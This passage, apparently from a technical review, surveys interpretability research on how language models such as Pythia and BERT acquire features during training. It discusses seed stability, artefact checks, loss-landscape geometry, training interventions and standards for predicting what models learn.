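Delisle and Tan's solution is to remove the dominant direction before fitting the dictionary and add it back afterwards. When they also tried this with crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B, the share of the top 50 features that recurred with another seed rose from 3–4% to 83–93%. Bayazit and colleagues used three seeds and got similar reconstruction errors, but that doesn't show the three dictionaries contained the same features.

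The type of penalty also matters. In the example, the two-feature version has a total activity of 125 instead of 100, so a penalty that keeps growing with activity favours the single feature. Sparse autoencoders with such a penalty shared 95 to 100 percent of their top features across seeds. Bayazit and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, but Ge and colleagues used one that levels off, which may make their crosscoders more prone to the problem. Stecher and colleagues' autoencoders keep only the 32 most active features, which is one of the designs in which Delisle and Tan found the problem.

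The largest activations also change during training. In layer 5 of Pythia 160M, Stecher and colleagues measured a maximum of 292 at step 10,000, 624 at step 40,000 and 290 at the end. Some features could therefore seem to grow or fade because the dominant direction changed. Refitting the dictionary with that direction removed at every checkpoint would show which features still grow or fade.

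## Checking a claim that something was learned at a given stage

A feature can seem to grow during training just because a few activation values got larger. Every other measurement of training needs similar checks. Suppose a curve changes at step 8,000, and a researcher concludes that the model learned to match brackets at that point. The conclusion depends on four premises:

- The change is not an artefact of the measurement.
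- It concerns bracket matching, and not something else that changed at the same time.
- The model uses what it acquired.
- The same thing happens in other training runs.

Most claims about what models learn, and when, need all four premises, but some need fewer. Someone who claims only that information became decodable doesn't have to show that the model uses it, and a claim about a single run doesn't have to hold for other runs.

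### Ruling out artefacts

The best test for an artefact is to repeat the measurement in a way that would remove the artefact but not a real change. For example, if an accuracy threshold might have created a jump, researchers can check whether the jump also appears in a continuous score.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* passes this test. In BERT, some attention heads suddenly begin to focus on words that are grammatically connected to the current one, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers dated each jump in a score f by finding the step t where its slope increased most:

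$$t^{*}=\arg\max_t\;\left\{f(t-\Delta)-2f(t)+f(t+\Delta)\right\}$$

If three evenly spaced checkpoints score 50, 51 and 60, the formula gives 50 − (2 × 51) + 60 = 8 at the middle one. It gives a date for any curve, even one with no real jump, so the result needs a separate check. The jumps remained in continuous scores, and in plots of the scores against the size of the weights instead of the training step.

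Choosing the most extreme checkpoint can also exaggerate a result. To avoid this, Dahiya and Blondin used separate sets of names to study a dip in Pythia 160M's accuracy at choosing between two names. They located the dip with one set and measured it with the other, and found the same low point. With new names and new sentence templates, accuracy there was 34.2%, still well below chance.

The learning-rate schedule is harder to rule out. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much their probes' directions changed between checkpoints. The change grew until about step 2,000, when the learning rate stopped rising, and later shrank as the learning rate fell. A higher learning rate would move the model's representations more, whatever the model was learning. Retraining with a longer warm-up would show whether the turning point moves with the schedule.

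LLC estimates can fail the test in large models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tried the usual sampler on Pythia 1B. Under standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull towards the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull and not the loss.

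### Separating the content from its correlates

To test whether a change concerns particular content, researchers can vary that content and keep everything else the same. At the low point in Dahiya and Blondin's experiment, some heads raise the score of the repeated name, John. They might be copying the name, or just responding to repetition. Dahiya and Blondin replaced what these heads read at the first "John" with what they would have read if that name had been Mary, and left the second "John" alone. The heads' contribution shifted from John towards Mary in all four models tested, so the heads copy names.

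Nobody can do this directly with a measure of loss geometry, because it has no names or brackets to swap. Ji and colleagues instead compared geometry with a computation they had already located by other means, bracket matching in Pythia 1B. The model reads a string such as "( [ ]" and has to predict the bracket that closes the most recent open one. The fully trained model gets this right about 60% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which would usually be legal too.

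Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one feedforward block, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed components, restored them until most of the performance returned, and traced what each one reads and writes. They assigned 26 components to five stages, which encode the brackets, keep track of the open ones, find the type that must close next, turn it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. To test this account, they removed the directions that carry the list of open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but barely changed when they removed the same number of random directions.

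They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. Let K(u) measure how far the model's predictions move when one component's weights change by u. For small changes of size r in random directions z, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,K(rz)\approx r^2A,\qquad A=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,F$$

The Fisher information matrix F contains the second derivatives of K. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the average steepness. Ji and colleagues kept the changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions, which avoids the problem with the usual sampler.

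If a component becomes more important for matching brackets, removing it should hurt performance more, and small changes to its weights should alter the predictions more. So Ji and colleagues tested whether a component's steepness and the effect of removing it changed at the same checkpoints. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. Each figure below is a rank correlation between the changes in these two measures from one checkpoint to the next, given as the median over all components.

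| Steepness of a component compared with | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| The effect of removing that component | 0.51 |
| The median effect of removing any component | 0.50 |
| The effect of removing a random other component | 0.26 |

The 0.51 correlation is weaker evidence that geometry follows each component's role than it looks, because steepness matched the trend of the whole model almost equally well. Suppose the steepness of head A changes by +3, +1 and −2 over three intervals, while the effect of removing head A changes by +6, +2 and −1, and the effect of removing head B by +5, +1 and −3. Head A's steepness is perfectly rank-correlated with both effects, so you can't tell from it which head changed its role. Steepness did carry some information about individual components, since for 82% of them it matched their own removal effect better than these comparisons would predict. But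 the median correlation was 0.56 inside the bracket circuit and 0.49 outside it, so steepness would be a poor way to find the circuit. When Ji and colleagues compared the values themselves instead of their changes, the correlation was only 0.15.

A component's steepness depends partly on the rest of the network, so a head can become steeper even if its own weights stay the same. Ji and colleagues attributed 44% of the changes in a component's steepness to the weights after it, 35% to the weights before it and 21% to its own weights.

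Two other measures were more specific. One is the curvature of K when the component's whole output gets slightly stronger or weaker. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removing the same component and 0.12 with the model-wide trend. But removing a component means reducing its output to zero, so the curvature and the removal effect are closely related by construction.

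The other measure, the main part of an LLC estimate, counts tightly constrained directions. Its correlations were 0.40 and 0.13, but the 0.40 fell to 0.09 within the bracket circuit. A component can become more important without raising the count. For example, if K(θ) = ½s²(θ − 1)² and the trained value of θ is 1, the LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but setting θ to zero raises K by 0.5 when s is 1 and by 50 when s is 10.

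A change in geometry at step 8,000 is therefore reasonable evidence that the model's processing of these strings changed around then. It is weak evidence about which component changed, and it doesn't show what the model learned. We know that the measurements concern brackets and what the components do only because Ji and colleagues chose strings of brackets and intervened on the components. The results may not extend far beyond these strings. In the finished model, an LLC estimate ranked the components in much the same order as removing them did, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was 0.16 for brackets in ordinary text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit.

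### Showing that the model uses it

Probes can decode information that a model doesn't use, so finding out when the model starts using it requires interventions at several checkpoints. Trott describes attention heads that link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to a word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". In a small Pythia model, this attention grew at the same time as the model's ability to separate the meanings. Removing these heads made no difference early in training, but later it did more harm than removing other heads. Even then, models kept some of the ability, especially larger models, where several heads do similar work.

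This kind of redundancy can make an important component look useless. For example, when a and b are both 1, the output a + b − ab is 1. It stays at 1 if only one of them is set to 0, but falls to 0 if both are. Ji and colleagues similarly found that removing all eight heads of Pythia 1B's first layer did far more damage than the separate removals added together.

The effect of an intervention can also reverse during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced Pythia 160M's activations at the second "John" with random vectors of the same length. This raised the correct name's lead over the repeated one by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. Someone who tested only the finished model would conclude that the information at this position helps, and would miss that it did harm earlier in training.

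Even if removing a structure harms the model, that doesn't prove the model relies on it in normal operation. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* points out that a structure left over from early training may be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes damage. Biderman and colleagues mention a well-known example, neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class. Later studies found that these neurons, which had looked like a good way to interpret the network, harm performance and are remnants of early training.

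A stronger test is to prevent the structure from forming. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* did this by adding a penalty to BERT's loss:

$$L=L_{\text{BERT}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

D(i) contains the words that depend grammatically on word i. For each of these words, γ is the largest attention weight between it and word i. A positive λ suppresses attention between the two words, and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows averages over three runs at step 100,000. In the grammar test, BLiMP, the model has to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%.

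| Attention to grammatically connected words | Loss on hidden words | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 75% |

When the attention was suppressed throughout training, the jump in grammar accuracy never happened. This can't be entirely because the model was worse overall, since encouraging the attention raised the loss even more but left grammar accuracy at 74%. The suppressed model still scored well above chance, so it must have handled some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty may also have blocked other uses of attention between these words, which are often close together. Applying a similar penalty to attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help separate the explanations.

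Without this experiment, the evidence would have been ambiguous, because among normally trained runs with different random seeds, those with more of this attention were no better at grammar.

The effect also depended on timing. Suppressing the attention for 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, but the advantage disappeared with longer training. If suppression continued well past about step 6,000, the attention pattern never formed properly, even after the researchers removed the penalty. Removing the penalty around step 6,000, when the suppressed model was having a sudden improvement of its own, gave the worst results.

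Researchers can also make a structure easier to form. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token head's function into the attention calculation, so that induction needed only one layer. One-layer models then gained the ability to benefit from a long context, and deeper models gained it earlier. This links the circuit's formation to the ability much more directly than the fact that both appear at the same point in training. Honarvar's experiment with trajectory modes also intervened in training, by blocking directions, but it didn't show what the model computes with them.

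### Changing the data to change what forms

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, intervened on the training data instead. They start from a table of susceptibilities, χ, with a row for each attention head and a column for each token in context. If dh is a small change in the weight given to each token, and dμ is the resulting change in the measurements of the heads, then

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh=\chi^{+}d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

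The second equation solves for the change in the data that would produce a desired change in the heads. It uses the pseudoinverse χ⁺, which gives the smallest of the data changes that come closest to the target. In the singular value decomposition of χ, each mode pairs a pattern across heads, u, with a pattern across tokens, v, and has a strength σ. Changing the token weights along v/σ changes the heads along u.

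In the three-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages, the second mode connects the induction circuit with repeated sequences. Wang and Murfet retrained the model with the loss on the relevant tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four seeds for each setting. Induction heads hardly formed at 0, and they formed sooner and more strongly at 2 and 4 than at the normal setting of 1. Models trained at 1 usually had one induction head, while those trained at 4 often had three.

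This supports the earlier interpretation of the mode, because changing the weights of unrelated tokens should not have affected induction heads so specifically. But it doesn't show that the method needs susceptibilities, since marking every repeated sequence might give the same result. Many of the chosen tokens repeat an earlier sequence, so ignoring the model's errors on them removes most of the training signal for induction.

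Their other experiment is harder to explain this way. They trained a transformer to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. Two rules fit all the training strings: "Nested", which checks the nesting, and "Equal-Count", which only checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which Wang and Murfet left out of training and used as a test. A model scores close to 100% on these strings if it follows Nested and close to zero if it follows Equal-Count.

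When two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Added strings | Intended effect | Measured effect | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 31% |
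| Nested except for two extra closing parentheses | Raise the LLC of Nested | Raised it, with little change for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| Almost equal numbers of each parenthesis | Raise the LLC of Equal-Count | Lowered both, especially that of Nested | 50% |

The first set of strings made all 100 models learn Equal-Count. The second set moved the models towards Nested, as intended, but not for the expected reason. An experiment can therefore produce the predicted behaviour even when part of the explanation behind it is wrong.

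### Comparing runs with different random seeds

The parentheses task also shows why one run isn't enough. With the original data, every model fits the training strings, but the random seed and the order of the data determine which rule it learns. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds treat the differences as noise. Averaging over seeds in this task would hide the main finding.

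Dahiya and Blondin's result recurred in all nine additional runs of Pythia 160M, with accuracy falling below chance each time and reaching 27.7% on average. They also found related reversals in two GPT-2 runs and in OLMo, though they don't assume that these models use the same circuit.

Whether a change occurs at the same step in every training run can depend on model size. Van der Wal and colleagues described the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and variance, then fitted a model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states. In Pythia 160M, the first change of state came at step 2,000 in all ten runs. In Pythia 410M, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even after the researchers excluded two runs with loss spikes. A single 410M run would therefore be a poor guide to when the change happens in another.

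Runs can also agree because they have all learned very little. On multiple-choice tests, the runs' answers agreed most around step 1,000, with a score of about 0.7, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By step 10,000, the score had fallen to about 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all start with the same wrong answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of five Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They found four phases:

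| Steps | Similarity between runs | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Hardly changes | All tokens get similar probabilities |
| 16–256 | Rises sharply | Predictions approach word frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | Falls sharply | Models begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | The benefit from a long context begins to grow |

The loss falls throughout training in every run, even when the runs become less alike. The smallest models end training about as different from one another as they began. The runs' predictions of common words and function words such as "the" become fairly similar, but their predictions of rare words end up further apart than they were at the start. The claim that models begin to use context after step 256 holds across runs, but a claim about what they learn from the context may not.

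More seeds can't rule out an artefact of the learning-rate schedule, because all these runs use the same one. The last phase begins at about the time the warm-up ends, and Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may have affected their results.

Seeds matter less for some kinds of content. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations. It converted accuracy to a learning score from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the seeds. The median gap was 0.02, but in a tenth of cases it was at least 0.16. When accuracy is well above chance, a gap of 0.16 corresponds to about 8 percentage points of accuracy. The score shrinks differences near chance, so a small gap there could reflect a larger difference in accuracy.

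Researchers can also find out when a run settles on a solution by restarting several copies from one checkpoint, each with a different random order of the data, and comparing the results. In earlier experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, copies that split off early could end up with quite different solutions, while those that split off later ended up with closely related ones. In the parentheses task, this method could show when a run settles on Nested or Equal-Count, which might be well before the model's answers show which one it is.

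### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, under which understanding training should give people three abilities, listed in order of difficulty. The first is to predict a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it starts. The second is to intervene when a run is heading toward an undesirable result. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance.

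| Result | Predict | Intervene | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Dahiya and Blondin | No | No | No |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | No | No | No |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Only late in the run | No | No |
| *Sudden Drops in the Loss* | No | Yes, by changing the penalty during training | Partly |
| Wang and Murfet, induction heads | Direction of the effect | No | Yes, in a small model |
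| Wang and Murfet, parentheses | Direction of the effect | No | Yes for Equal-Count, partly for Nested |

Ji and colleagues, like Dahiya and Blondin, intervened on saved checkpoints. Their interventions provide good evidence about what those checkpoints compute but don't change a training run. Van der Wal and colleagues could tell which 410M runs would finish badly, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* is rated only "partly" for design because the researchers found the best length of suppression by trying several. Wang and Murfet designed a result by choosing their data before training began, without ever correcting a run in progress, so the three abilities don't have to be achieved in order.

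Biderman and colleagues consider these abilities necessary for understanding, but not sufficient. A scaling law can predict the loss without explaining what the model learns. Developers can also design a model without such an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers filtered the training data to remove text related to a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. The models didn't acquire that knowledge, and the developers didn't need to know when or how a model would have learned it.

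Methods that look inside the model mainly lack evidence that they can predict new abilities. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new abilities, including that from the LLC, is retrospective. Researchers find the mechanism in a finished model and then look for signs of it in earlier checkpoints. In a fairer test, they would record before training starts which ability should appear, between which steps, and which internal change should come first.
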